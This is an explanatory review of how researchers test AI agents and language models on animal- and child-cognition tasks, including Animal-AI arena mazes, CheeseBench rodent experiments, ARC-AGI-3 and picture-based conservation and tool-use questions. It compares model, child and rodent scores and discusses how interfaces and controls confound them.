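To test how well an agent could do through simple attraction to food, Crosby and colleagues wrote a short program that compares the colors in the left and right halves of the camera image and steers toward food and away from danger. It passed 72.5% of the tasks with Y-shaped mazes, where the agent can usually see both rewards from the start, but none of the detour tasks. An agent that passes many detour tasks is therefore doing more than heading for food it can see.

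Other tasks test object permanence, the understanding that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In one example from *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023), the software holds the agent still while a green sphere drops behind a blue wall. When the agent can move again, no reward is visible in the camera image. An agent that reacts only to what it sees has nothing to steer toward, while one that keeps track of the sphere should go and look behind the wall.

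With several hiding places, an agent could search them one after another and find the sphere without remembering anything. In an animal laboratory, the experimenter would end the trial after the first choice. The arena has no experimenter, so the designers use raised platforms that the agent can leave but not climb back onto. In one version with three hiding places, each has its own ramp and an agent that takes the wrong ramp can't return, so guessing would work about a third of the time.

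### The 2019 competition

In the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics, 60 teams spent four months training agents for tests they hadn't seen. Most used deep reinforcement learning. The table compares Crosby and colleagues' simple program with the competitors that beat it overall.

| Type of task | Simple program | Average competitor | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-shaped mazes | 72.5% | 76.3% | 88.4% |
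| Detours and cylinders | 0% | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| Hidden objects | 0% | 8.0% | 25.6% |
| Comparing quantities | 41.1% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Tool use | 0.8% | 3.4% | 9.5% |

The average competitor passed about 41% of the tasks that involve comparing quantities, but the simple program did just as well without being able to count, so this score doesn't show that competitors could count. The detour and hidden-object scores are much lower, but they are better evidence of some ability beyond approaching food, because the program scored zero on both.

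The competition's website, *Animal-AI Olympics*, scores the cylinder tests separately from the other detour tests. The ten best teams averaged 48% on the cylinders and 12% on the other detours. However, the nine cylinder tests include opaque and transparent tubes, and the site gives one score for both types, so the results don't show whether the sight of food drew the agents into the wall.

The winning agent, Trrrrr, also shows how training can give an agent an additional goal. Its developer added a small reward for upward movement, which made it seek out ramps. This helped in some tasks, but in one hidden-object task it circled on a large ramp instead of searching for the reward.

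### Children in the same arena

Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks, four from each level, into an online game for children. Fifty-nine children aged 6 to 10 completed all 40. The main analysis excluded seven who failed more than half of the level 1 tasks, in case the game had malfunctioned for them. The same rule and missing data reduced the competition entries to 30 agents.

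The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the agents 34%. The two groups did about equally well on levels 1 and 2, but the children did better on all eight other levels. At least six children solved each task. In the detour task with the transparent barrier, the two highest-scoring agents drove into it and kept pushing toward the reward, much as Köhler's chickens did at a fence.

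Small changes in layout also affected the agents. Trrrrr succeeded when it had to get around a Y-shaped fence from one side, but failed when it and the reward swapped places. On a task that rewarded waiting for more food, the runner-up, ironbar, did well and Trrrrr did badly. When a similar task included periods of darkness, their results reversed. Voudouris and colleagues suspect that neither agent had a general ability to wait and that each succeeded because of some detail of the layout.

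The children and agents were tested under unequal conditions. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and could improve as they played. They also played at home, where a parent or older sibling might have helped. But the agents had trained extensively in the arena, while the children had only a two-minute video and some practice rounds.

Beyret and colleagues had put human performance on the tests at close to 100%, but the children scored well below that, and their scores didn't rise reliably with age. Children who often played games with a joystick tended to have a different pattern of results from those who didn't, so the tests probably partly measure skill at video games.

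The children also did badly on two tasks based on pulling a string or hook, although human infants can solve a real version at around 42 weeks. The hook in the game is too large for a player to see all at once. The agent can't pull, so the player has to push one end of the hook while facing away from the reward, or back into the hook. A seven-year-old who fails this task presumably still understands that pulling a string brings a toy closer, so failure may not show that any other player, including a language model, lacks that understanding.

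### Language models at the controls

The competition agents trained in the arena. In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three general-purpose models with no extra training on the same 40 tasks as the child study. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

At each turn, the harness sent the model an image from the agent's camera and its current score, presented as "health". The model replied with a short script made up of three commands:

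- *Go* moved the agent forward or backward by a chosen number of units.
- *Turn* rotated it by a chosen number of degrees, which the software rounded down to a multiple of six.
- *Think* had no effect in the arena. It gave the model a place to describe what it saw and plan its next move.

The software carried out the script and sent back a new image. The model's input included the full record of the current task but nothing from earlier tasks. The model could send at most 30 scripts per task. Each model attempted every task three times, because its replies varied even at the setting meant to make them most repeatable. This gave 12 attempts per level and 120 per model.

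The instructions gave the models a goal and much of the information they needed to reach it. The models were to collect all the green and yellow balls as quickly as possible, take the yellow ones first, and remember that some might be behind the agent. The instructions also stated that transparent walls are solid, which a pheasant or a monkey has to learn by bumping into one. Ignorance of this rule is therefore an unlikely explanation for a model's failure on a transparent detour. A model's success would also mean something different from an animal's, because the model might simply be following the instructions.

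The models passed some tasks on levels 1 and 2, where they had to reach visible food or choose the better reward. Their scores fell sharply at level 3, which introduces obstacles. Beyond level 3, they occasionally succeeded on levels 5, 6 and 8 and scored very low on the rest. None of them beat the ten best competition agents on any level. They came close on levels 3, 8, 9 and 10, but both groups scored so low there that the tests hardly distinguished between them.

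The children did better than the models on every level. Mecattaf and colleagues compared the models' scores with the middle half of the children's scores. That range extended down to the models' very low scores on only four of the ten levels (4, 5, 9 and 10), where some children did about as badly as the models.

These results rest on only four different tasks per level. If a model passed one extra task on all three attempts, its score for that level would rise by 25 percentage points. A repeated attempt shows how consistent a model is on that task, but it adds little information about other tasks of the same kind. (Whether such repeats can count as separate subjects is a further problem for comparisons with animals.)

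Mecattaf and colleagues also added a worked example to the instructions, with images and commands from a practice arena, to give the models something like the children's introductory video. The example showed how to move, which areas to avoid and how to push boxes aside, and it ended with the agent collecting a green ball. They used it only on levels 1 to 3 because the images made each run more expensive.

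The example made no notable difference overall. Claude did slightly worse on level 1, better on level 2 and the same on level 3. Gemini did worse on two levels and improved on none. GPT-4o was unchanged on level 1 and improved on levels 2 and 3, where it reached the lower end of the children's middle range. With so few tasks, chance alone might produce changes in both directions. The results still suggest that unfamiliarity with the controls and objects was not the main reason for the failures. If it had been, showing them to the models should have helped all three.

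All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. None of the studies described here tested a model from 2025 or 2026 in the arena. The journal version of the paper by Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, published in February 2025, cited Mecattaf and colleagues' experiment as its example of a test on language models.

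A new test would also have to account for newer models possibly having read about the 900 tasks in training, since the tasks are now public. *Articulated Animal AI* (Lucas and Prémont-Schwarz, 2024) presents a successor environment that gives the agent limbs and randomizes the tests, which makes memorized solutions less useful.

### What else could have lowered the scores

The models saw much less of the arena than the children did. A child watched a continuous picture, while a model received one image after each script, however long the script ran. A model that turned the agent 180 degrees could miss a reward 90 degrees to the right, because the camera passed over it between images. This is a particular problem for object-permanence tasks. If a sphere rolled behind a wall while a script was running, the model would get one image with the sphere and a later one without it, and neither would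 show where the sphere went. A failure to look behind the correct wall would then be weak evidence about the model's grasp of object permanence.

Steering was also coarse. The children and the competition agents could adjust their course continuously, but a model had to choose a direction and distance and then wait for the result. The instructions advised against turns of less than 25 degrees. They also said not to turn and move in the same script, so each correction used up one of the 30. Suppose the agent is pointing 10 degrees to one side of a sphere 15 units away. If it drives straight on, it passes the sphere's center at a distance of

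15 × sin 10° ≈ 2.6 units,

which is more than twice its own width. Mecattaf and colleagues saw many near misses of this kind. The agent often ended up beyond the sphere and had to turn around and line up again. Tasks with several rewards or narrow routes suffered most from the limit on scripts.

The models also could not learn from one task to the next, because they began each one with only the instructions. A child who misjudged the controls in the first task had 39 more in which to improve. Mecattaf and colleagues did not keep all 40 tasks in a single growing record because processing so much text and so many images would have cost too much.

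These problems make the gap between the models and the children hard to explain. They could account for much of it on level 1, where a player mainly has to find a sphere and drive into it. Their effect on later levels is less clear, because a model that steers badly will fail a detour or tool task even if it has worked out what to do. Mecattaf and colleagues acknowledge that on some tasks, controlling the agent may be harder than the reasoning. They propose training models on simple navigation first, so that the harder tests would reveal more about reasoning.

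### Telling bad steering from missing object permanence

Another approach is to measure steering separately. O-PIAAGETS, a set of tests for the Animal-AI arena, contains more than 13,000 object-permanence tasks and many more basic ones. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) uses 2,188 tasks from an adapted version of it. One group is based on a test in which primates watch an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. In 359 of these tasks the reward disappears from view. In another 239 it stays visible, because the walls are transparent or nothing stands in front of it, but the agent still has to deal with the ramps and hazards.

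The visible tasks are a control condition. An agent that fails them has a problem with seeing, steering or avoiding hazards, so its failures on the hidden tasks don't show that it lacks object permanence. If it passes the visible tasks and fails the hidden ones, hiding the reward must cause the failure, though the agent may have forgotten where the reward went rather than failed to understand that it still exists.

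Burden and colleagues built this reasoning into a statistical model. In simplified form, it treats an agent's chance of success as a product,

P(success) = *N* × *V* × *H*,

where *N* is the chance that the agent can navigate the layout, *V* is the chance that it can see well enough, and *H* is the chance that it can keep track of a hidden reward. The factors are multiplied because strength in one can't make up for weakness in another: perfect memory won't help an agent that falls off every ramp. When the reward stays visible, *H* is 1. For closely matched tasks, *H* is therefore roughly the success rate with a hidden reward divided by the rate with a visible one.

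Two hypothetical agents that each pass 45% of the hidden tasks would score the same on the object-permanence test alone, even if they failed for different reasons. If the first passes 50% of the visible tasks, its *H* is 0.9, and it mainly has trouble moving around the arena. If the second passes 90% of the visible tasks, its *H* is 0.5, and it mainly has trouble when the object is hidden.

Real tasks differ in many ways at once, such as the distance to the reward and how long it stays hidden. The full method therefore estimates each ability from the features of every task the agent has attempted. For navigation, the basic formula is

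*N* = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − distance)),

with further adjustments for rewards that start behind the agent and for any tendency to favor one side. An agent with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of reaching a reward at distance 1, a 50% chance at distance 3 and a 12% chance at distance 5. The calculation starts with a wide range of possible abilities and gives more weight to those that best predict the agent's actual successes and failures. This is Bayesian inference, and its result is a range of plausible values instead of a single score. Burden and colleagues call the whole procedure triangulation, because it locates each ability by comparing results from tasks that make different demands.

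They first tried the method on 68 competition agents and 69 simple tasks. Two agents with similar success rates, 52% and 54%, had estimated navigation abilities of about 3.5 and 1.5 on a scale that went up to 5.3. These estimates had wide uncertainty, but they suggest the two agents failed for different reasons. For agents with moderate success rates, the method predicted results on new tasks better than the average score did.

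No one knows the true abilities of the competition agents, so Burden and colleagues also tested the method on 30 simulated agents. One team designed the agents and generated their results. A second team, which didn't know the designs, tried to work out the agents' strengths and weaknesses. Its descriptions were correct in about 75% of cases. It was especially good at recognizing agents that could keep track of hidden objects but had a specific weakness, such as driving into the red patches that end a task.

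The method failed on two simulated agents that followed a simple rule of going to the place where the reward was last visible. This rule works whenever the agent sees the reward disappear behind a wall, and the two agents passed 99% and 94% of the tasks. It doesn't work in a task adapted from an experiment on day-old chicks. In that task, a reward rolls away from the agent, the lights go out, and the reward changes direction in the dark. When the lights return, only one wall could be hiding it. An agent that understands this should go to that wall, while one that goes where it last saw the reward ends up in a hazard.

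Only 36 hidden-object tasks were of this type, compared with 359 based on the cups, so the failures hardly affected the estimate. Burden and colleagues conclude that a researcher would have to give extra weight to informative tasks like these. Adding more tasks that the trick can solve would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Burden and colleagues did not test language models. Mecattaf and colleagues gave each model four object-permanence tasks, far too few to separate this many abilities, but they suggest using O-PIAAGETS in future work. A useful first step would be to run the visible and hidden versions with the same model, controls and limit on scripts. If the model failed both equally often, there would be no reason to attribute its failures to a lack of object permanence.

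## Experiments in text grids with reward as the only guide

A text grid avoids most of the steering problems models had in the 3D arena, because one command moves the agent exactly one square. The arena's instructions also told the models which balls to collect, whereas in CheeseBench, the set of nine rodent experiments mentioned earlier, a model has to find out for itself what earns a reward.

### Nine rodent experiments as text

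| Task | What the agent has to do | Estimated rodent success |
|---|---|---|
| Morris water maze | Find an escape platform in a round pool | 85% |
| Barnes maze | Find the one escape hole among decoys | 80% |
| Star maze | Reach the goal through a set of corridors | 80% |
| T-maze | Choose the arm that holds the reward | 80% |
| Radial-arm maze | Collect food from four of eight arms | 70% |
| Delayed non-match | See a symbol, wait, then choose the other one | 80% |
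| Operant chamber | Press the correct one of two levers | 90% |
| Shuttle box | Cross to the other side after a signal, before a shock | 70% |
| Place preference | Spend more time in the chamber paired with reward | 75% |

The model can only go forward, turn or stay put, so it has to press levers and choose symbols by moving. The reward is a single number. For instance, a positive number replaces the food pellet and a negative one replaces the shock.

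Bugaud gives the model the same instructions for all nine tasks, telling it that it is in a behavioral experiment but never mentioning platforms, levers or shocks. The instructions also include general advice, such as to repeat what brings a positive reward, change what brings a negative one, and form and test hypotheses. The model therefore has some guidance besides reward. When it returns to a rewarded lever, it may be following the advice rather than learning from experience, as a rat in a lever box must, that a rewarded action is worth repeating.

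### One trial in the radial-arm maze

The radial-arm maze has eight corridors, or arms, that lead out from a center like spokes. In the trials that Sebastian, Diallo and colleagues (2013) describe in *Robust training attenuates TBI-induced deficits in reference and working memory*, the experimenter puts a little sweetened oatmeal at the end of four arms, always the same four for a given rat, and confines the hungry rat in a box at the center. Once released, the rat explores until it has found all the food or three minutes have passed.

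The rat makes a reference-memory error when it enters an arm that never holds food, because it could have learned from earlier trials which arms do. It makes a working-memory error when it goes back into an arm it has already visited on the same trial. The rats in this study had three to six days to get used to the maze and then 60 trials over six days.

In the text version, an arrow on the grid marks the agent. Suppose the model sends a series of moves that takes the agent up the north arm. The software returns the new grid, with a positive reward if the agent has reached food. The model might write "north arm done" in its 500-character note and try the next arm. It has at most 400 steps. By default, the harness keeps only the last five observations and their actions, so the visit to the north arm soon drops out of the record, and the note may be the model's only reminder of it.

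An agent that chose arms at random would have about a 3.5% chance of finding all four pieces of food before re-entering any arm. But an agent that always takes the next arm clockwise will find them all without a repeat, and it only has to remember the last arm it entered. A perfect score could therefore come from a good search plan instead of a good memory for places.

### What the models scored

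Bugaud tested thirteen models and two simple comparison agents. One agent chose its moves at random. The other was a small reinforcement-learning program that stored how much reward each action had brought in each situation and could plan a path back to a goal it had already found.

The software can draw each task in three ways: the whole maze from above, a partial view centered on the agent, or a rough first-person perspective made of text characters. A model's overall score uses its best result from any view on each task. Scores are roughly 5 to 15 percentage points lower with only the view from above. The last column of the table shows scores with that amount subtracted.

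| Agent | Overall score | Approximate score with one view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.7% | 72–82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 67–77% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 82.2% | 67–77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.1% | 66–76% |
| *Rodents (estimate)* | *78.9%* | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.6% | 61–71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 55–65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 53–63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 55.6% | 41–51% |
| Random agent | 38.0% | – |
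| Reinforcement-learning program | 31.2% | – |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B did best among the six open-weight models. Two larger models from the same family did no better. The weakest of the six, InternVL2.5-8B, scored 38.6%, about the same as the random agent.

The reinforcement-learning program came last overall, but it succeeded on 98% of trials in the operant chamber and 100% in the shuttle box, while failing every trial in the spatial mazes. Apparently, an agent can solve the first two tasks just by tracking which actions were rewarded. A language model that passes them may be relying on something equally simple, so its success isn't evidence that it acts because it values the outcome.

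The radial-arm maze produced the largest difference between the open-weight models and the best proprietary ones. No open-weight model scored above 10%, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90% and Opus 4.7 reached 100%. The proprietary models had the same instructions and short note, so Bugaud concludes that the interface did not make the task impossible for the weaker models. GPT-4.1 scored zero and mostly chose to stay where it was.

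The models' ranking reversed in the shuttle box. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B avoided the shock in 95% of trials. Most of the proprietary models avoided it in 10 to 40%, and the best, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 60%. Bugaud suggests that the newer models may be more cautious about acting early when the reward is noisy, which would slow their learning within the 50 steps allowed.

Another possibility is that the weaker model was more active. An agent that keeps moving back and forth will sometimes cross during the signal by luck. Researchers who use real shuttle boxes can check for this by counting crossings when no signal is on. In *Long-term moderate treadmill exercise promotes stress-coping strategies in male and female rats* (Lalanza, Sanchez-Roige and colleagues, 2015), female rats learned to avoid shocks faster than males, but they also crossed more often between trials, so their higher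 activity may explain some of their advantage. The same count for Qwen2.5-VL-32B would help show whether it was responding to the signal.

### Do the models match rodents?

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 7.8 points above the rodent estimate, a difference of seven successful trials out of 90 (ten for each of nine tasks).

Taking the best of three views also raises a score by chance. Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time on a task with each view. In ten trials per view, it might succeed six times with one, seven with another and nine with the third, and so score 90%. The best of three such results averages about 82%, so a model that is below the rodent estimate could appear to be above it. This effect is smaller on tasks that a model almost always passes or almost always fails. But if using only one view lowers every score by 5 to 15 points, three of the four models that beat the rodent estimate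 would drop below it, and Opus 4.7 could end up on either side.

The rodent figures are also rough. Rodent experiments usually record measures such as path length or number of errors, while CheeseBench needs the share of trials an animal passes. Bugaud estimated that share from the shape of published learning curves and describes the results as order-of-magnitude reference points. Bugaud's software page for the project gives the same nine percentages but cites different articles for five of them, so it is unclear how closely those five depend on any particular experiment.

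The 70% shuttle-box figure shows how much such an estimate can depend on the choice of animals and trials. The article number cited for it leads to a study by Lalanza and colleagues, although Bugaud's reference list gives a different title and different authors. In that study, male rats that had exercised on a treadmill for 32 weeks avoided the shock on an average of 105.6 out of 150 trials (70%), while sedentary males avoided it on 53%.

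The rodent figures cover 150 trials, including those on which the rats were still learning, although Bugaud presents them as the level animals reach after training. By the third session, the exercised males were avoiding about 82% of shocks, and by the fourth, every group of females was avoiding at least 90%. Most of the proprietary models would be even further behind if they were compared with these later figures.

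The proprietary models would look better if compared with rats at the same stage of learning. The models had only ten trials with each view. In Lalanza and colleagues' study, sedentary rats avoided fewer than 30% of shocks on trials 21 to 30, after twice as much practice. A score of 10 to 40% over the first ten trials is roughly what one might expect of an untrained rat.

The experiment cited for the radial-maze estimate used a water version, in which rats swim to escape platforms instead of collecting food, and it compared healthy rats with rats that had suffered brain injuries soon after birth. Bugaud estimates that 70% of the time, rats would collect every reward without re-entering an arm. The text version has no explicit penalty for re-entering one, so the models may have had an easier standard to meet.

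These results show that the best models do much better than random movement on most of the tasks. It is still unclear whether the models match rodents, because the gap between them is small and the results for both could shift by more than that gap.

### Other studies that withhold the goal

Few studies give a language model a reward without also describing the task. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), models learned in context, improving over repeated attempts when their input included their earlier answers and a numerical score for each. But every attempt began with a description of the task, so the scores measured how well the models did a task they had already been given.

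An experiment in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) instead removed the reward. (A POMDP is a mathematical description of a situation that an agent can only partly observe.) The researchers showed a language model sequences of actions and the observations that followed, without a task name, a reward or any sign of when an attempt had ended. The model could learn what the actions did without learning their purpose. It recovered some of the structure of these small worlds in every run, but in a world with the goal in a corner, it confused the agent with the goal in most runs, and in a world with lava, it never identified the lava as a hazard.

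*Twin* (2026) presents a harness for games in which neither the controls nor the goal is stated. The agent plays on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and works out the rules in three steps:

1. It writes a Python program that predicts what each action will do, and corrects the program until its predictions match every change it has seen.
2. It writes several guesses about what counts as winning, such as "every block is on a colored square" or "the player is in the top corner". (These two are made-up examples.)
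3. It uses the program to plan an efficient route to a position that would test one of the guesses. If the level ends in a win, the guess survives. If the agent reaches exactly that position and nothing happens, it discards the guess.

Every move has a visible result, so the agent can test its beliefs about the controls each time. It can test a guess about the goal only when it reaches the right position, which may take dozens of moves. It therefore gets constant feedback on P, the probability that an action leads to an outcome, but very little on U, the value of that outcome.

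The largest test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to explore, guess the goal, and reach it. Chollet (2026) reports that people can solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends on how few actions a player takes as well as on whether it finishes, so a very low score doesn't mean that a model completed almost nothing.

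Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on CheeseBench, scored 0.18% on ARC-AGI-3. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, examines why both models did so badly by comparing their recorded reasoning in every public game with a written solution. One common failure was relying on patterns from familiar games. Familiarity may have helped Opus 4.7 on CheeseBench, where the nine tasks are standard experiments and the instructions mention a behavioral experiment. But the two tests also differ in scoring and puzzle difficulty, so it isn't certain that familiarity caused the gap.

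A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, has since largely solved the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9%. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 98.6% and, on 96% of levels, used fewer actions than the median among people who completed the level. Language models can therefore now discover an unstated goal in a small, predictable game. But with a different harness, Astra's best score was only 62.7%.

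### Testing a model or a model with its interface

The 57% and 20% results mentioned earlier come from a larger set of runs in which Bugaud tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all nine CheeseBench tasks with different interface settings. Each row of the table changes one setting and keeps the others at their defaults, which are in bold.

| Setting | Scores |
|---|---|
| Past steps kept in the record | 1: 57.0%; 3: 46.7%; **5: 31.1%**; 10: 26.7% |
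| Maximum moves per reply | 1: 28.9%; 4: 51.9%; **8: 45.9%**; 16: 20.0% |
| Instructions | **Standard: 46.7%**; shortened: 35.6%; with step-by-step reasoning: 31.9%; with example runs: 29.6% |

With sixteen moves per reply, the model must plan far ahead without seeing any results, and one wrong turn can spoil the moves after it. The effect of the record is harder to explain. Bugaud suggests that the model can't pick out what matters from a longer history, and that it uses its own short note better when it has little else to rely on.

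The three bold entries range from 31.1% to 46.7%, although all come from the same model with the same settings. A fourth run with those settings scored 41.5%. Chance or some unrecorded difference between runs was therefore enough to produce that range. The scores for different instructions fall almost entirely within it, so they are weak evidence that step-by-step reasoning or worked examples do harm. The 57.0% and 20.0% results fall about ten points outside it, so they are more likely to reflect a real effect of the interface.

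The same model scored 68.0% in the main results, 21 points higher than its best run with default settings. The runs in the table may have used only one view, but that would explain at most 15 points of the difference. Someone who saw only the 31.1% run would conclude that the model does worse than random movement.

The format of the maze also affects scores. When Bugaud replaced the text with pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 68.0% to 43.0%, which Bugaud attributes to noisy images. *SpatialBench* (2026) tested other models on small mazes and found an even larger effect within text. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of five-by-five mazes given as a sequence of tokens, but only 34% when they were laid out as a visual grid. CheeseBench also uses visual grids, so some of its failures may come from difficulty in reading the maze. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed completely without step-by-step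 reasoning and solved 78% with it, which is another reason not to generalize from the lower score in the table above.

GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 show that the interface still matters for a much stronger model. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

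| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort looks very important in the standard harness, where the best and worst settings differ by 45 points, but with OpenAI's features the difference is about three points. Keeping more of the past also helped Astra greatly, although a longer record seemed to hurt the small model on CheeseBench. An experimenter therefore can't pick one amount of memory that is fair to every model.

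ARC Prize now reports both scores, the standard-harness score to compare models that all have the same minimal interface, and the other to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. Neither score measures the model alone, since the standard harness also determines what the model can remember. If Astra had taken the test only with the standard harness, a researcher might have concluded that it couldn't work out the goals of the harder games. The second result shows that it could if it kept its earlier reasoning.

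A success is therefore usually stronger evidence about ability than a failure, provided that the interface didn't solve the task itself. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and built its own tools for each game, including a program that solved mazes and one that predicted patrolling guards' movements. The people who took the test had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its software.

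## Tool-use and object tests given as pictures and questions

In picture and video tests, the model sees a scene, such as a ball going under one of three cups, and answers a question about it. Because the model doesn't have to act, it can't fail by steering badly, as it could on a detour task in the simulated arena, or by misreading the maze, as it could in a text grid.

### Twelve basic abilities

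The largest such test covers 12 abilities that psychologists have studied in children. Li, Gao and colleagues put 1,503 questions to 230 models in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025, first posted in October 2024). To test object permanence, for example, they used videos in which someone hides a ball under a cup and shuffles the cups, and asked where the ball was. They rotated the order of the answer options so that a model couldn't gain by favoring the first one. The table shows five of the abilities.

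| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 91.9% | 96.9% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7% | 77.5% | 85.1% | 69.0% |
| Conservation of quantity | 88.9% | 70.0% | 78.4% | 46.6% |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5% | 58.8% | 75.5% | 58.2% |
| Object permanence | 88.1% | 52.9% | 57.0% | 32.4% |

These models beat people on tool use and did far worse on object permanence, although human infants search for hidden objects long before they are skilled with tools. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the tool questions need only still pictures and the object permanence test requires a model to follow a hidden ball through a video. The tool questions may also be too easy to reveal much, since a model that associates hammers with nails could answer many of them without working out what a hammer does.

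To look for shortcuts of this kind, Li and colleagues paired 45 questions with altered versions that had the same wording but the opposite answer. One original picture shows a bridge that seems to narrow with distance, and the model has to recognize that its width is constant. A suitable partner would show a bridge that really does narrow. A model that has learned to answer "constant" for every bridge would get the first right and the second wrong.

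Most models did better than chance on both versions but worse than people. Some, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and below chance on the altered versions, which suggests they relied on familiar patterns. With only 45 pairs, fewer than four per ability, the experiment can't show which abilities depend most on shortcuts.

### Does the amount stay the same?

Piaget also tested whether children understand conservation, the principle that an amount stays the same when only its shape or arrangement changes. A young child who watches water go from a short glass into a tall one often thinks there is now more of it. In *Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation Without Understanding More-or-Less*, Luo, Lyu and colleagues (2024) gave five models several three-picture series showing such changes. GPT-4o was right 97% of the time on these series, but only 31% of the time when asked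 to compare two numbers or lengths in a single picture. All the changes they describe left the amount the same, so a model could have scored 100% on the series by always answering "the same".

An overlapping team, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), later added the missing control in *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*. They filmed 192 changes that preserve an amount and 192 matching ones that don't. In the second set, the experimenter might add a coin to a row while spreading it out, or leave some of the water in the first glass. The models saw frames from each video and could answer "the same", "more" or "less". The last column of the table shows how often each model got both videos in a pair right.

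| | Amount unchanged | Amount changed | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6% | 98.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 43.9% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 45.4% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 35.8% | 33.1% |
| InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO | 96.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

InternVL-3.5-1B-MPO, one of the smallest of the 112 models, scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the amount was unchanged. The second column shows that it answered "the same" almost regardless of what happened, so without the matching videos it would have seemed to perform nearly as well as a person.

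Luo and colleagues put chance at 33% for getting both right, and conclude that only three models beat it. But a model that guesses separately on two questions with three options each will get both right only

1/3 × 1/3 ≈ 11%

of the time. By that standard, 27 models scored above chance. The best ones evidently get some information from the videos, so the "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong, although they remain far below people.

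Two further controls tested how much the wording of the questions affected the answers. When 62 of the models received the same questions with blank white frames, they answered "the same" roughly 70 to 85% of the time. With no images at all, models gave that answer about 70% of the time. Random guessing would produce it a third of the time, so the question itself biases models toward "the same".

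Changing the text could also reverse the models' tendency to answer "the same". When 12 models read a written description instead of watching the video, they still tended to answer "the same" about coins and straws, but they usually said that the amount of water or playdough had changed. They were right in only 1 to 4% of the water and playdough cases where the amount hadn't changed. In a separate run, adding a definition of conservation before each question didn't help, but the definition states that quantities stay the same, so it may have encouraged the wrong answer on videos where the quantity did change.

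The models also did about as well with 3 frames as with 16, which makes it less likely that they failed just because they missed the crucial moment. The strongest models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better. Luo and colleagues leave open whether a model that fails these questions is any worse at planning or using tools.

### Choosing a tool from a picture

In harder tool questions, the obvious answer is missing. In *PhysToolBench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 32 models more than 1,000 pictures of numbered objects, each with a task such as tightening a screw. The model had to give the number of the object it would use, or answer "None", and could assume that nothing else was available.

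GPT-5, the best model overall, answered 90% of questions correctly when an ordinary tool for the task was present. It scored 46% when it had to use an object in an unfamiliar way, such as turning a screw with a coin. It did worst, at 37%, when the right tool was broken, as with a cracked plunger. Five people who took the test scored between 82% and 89% on the improvised tools and at least 90% on the broken ones.

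Prismatic-7B, a small model, scored highest on the broken-tool questions, at 56%, but got only 7% of the ordinary questions right. Zhang and colleagues read its reasoning and found that it answered "None" to almost every question. As with the coins and water, a model that repeats one answer can appear to have an ability when that answer is correct for most questions in a group.

GPT-5 failed on broken tools partly because it didn't examine the objects closely enough. Its score rose from 37% to 55% when a program first cut out each object and had the model examine it separately. The model presumably already had the information that a cracked plunger doesn't work, but it either didn't detect the crack or didn't take it into account.

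In *ToolDex*, Elmoghany, Li and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a similar test with real tabletop scenes. They recorded people using everyday objects as tools and asked the models which objects could do each job. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored 80%. The scoring was generous because a model could list several tools and was marked correct if any of them matched the one the person had used.

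The models also had to draw a box around the tool. The score is the area the model's box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.89 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.56, although they had been equally good at naming tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro named a correct tool 78% of the time but scored 0.01 for its boxes. A score that low could mean the model and the scoring program used different coordinate formats, so it is weak evidence that the model couldn't see where the tool was.

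### Naming a pestle and crushing nuts

Suppose an agent has to crush some nuts and can see a spoon, a cup and a pestle. It can name the pestle in one answer, but crushing the nuts takes a series of movements, each of which depends on the result of the last. The agent has to press down, notice that a few nuts have slid aside whole, push them back, and press again, perhaps harder or at a different angle.

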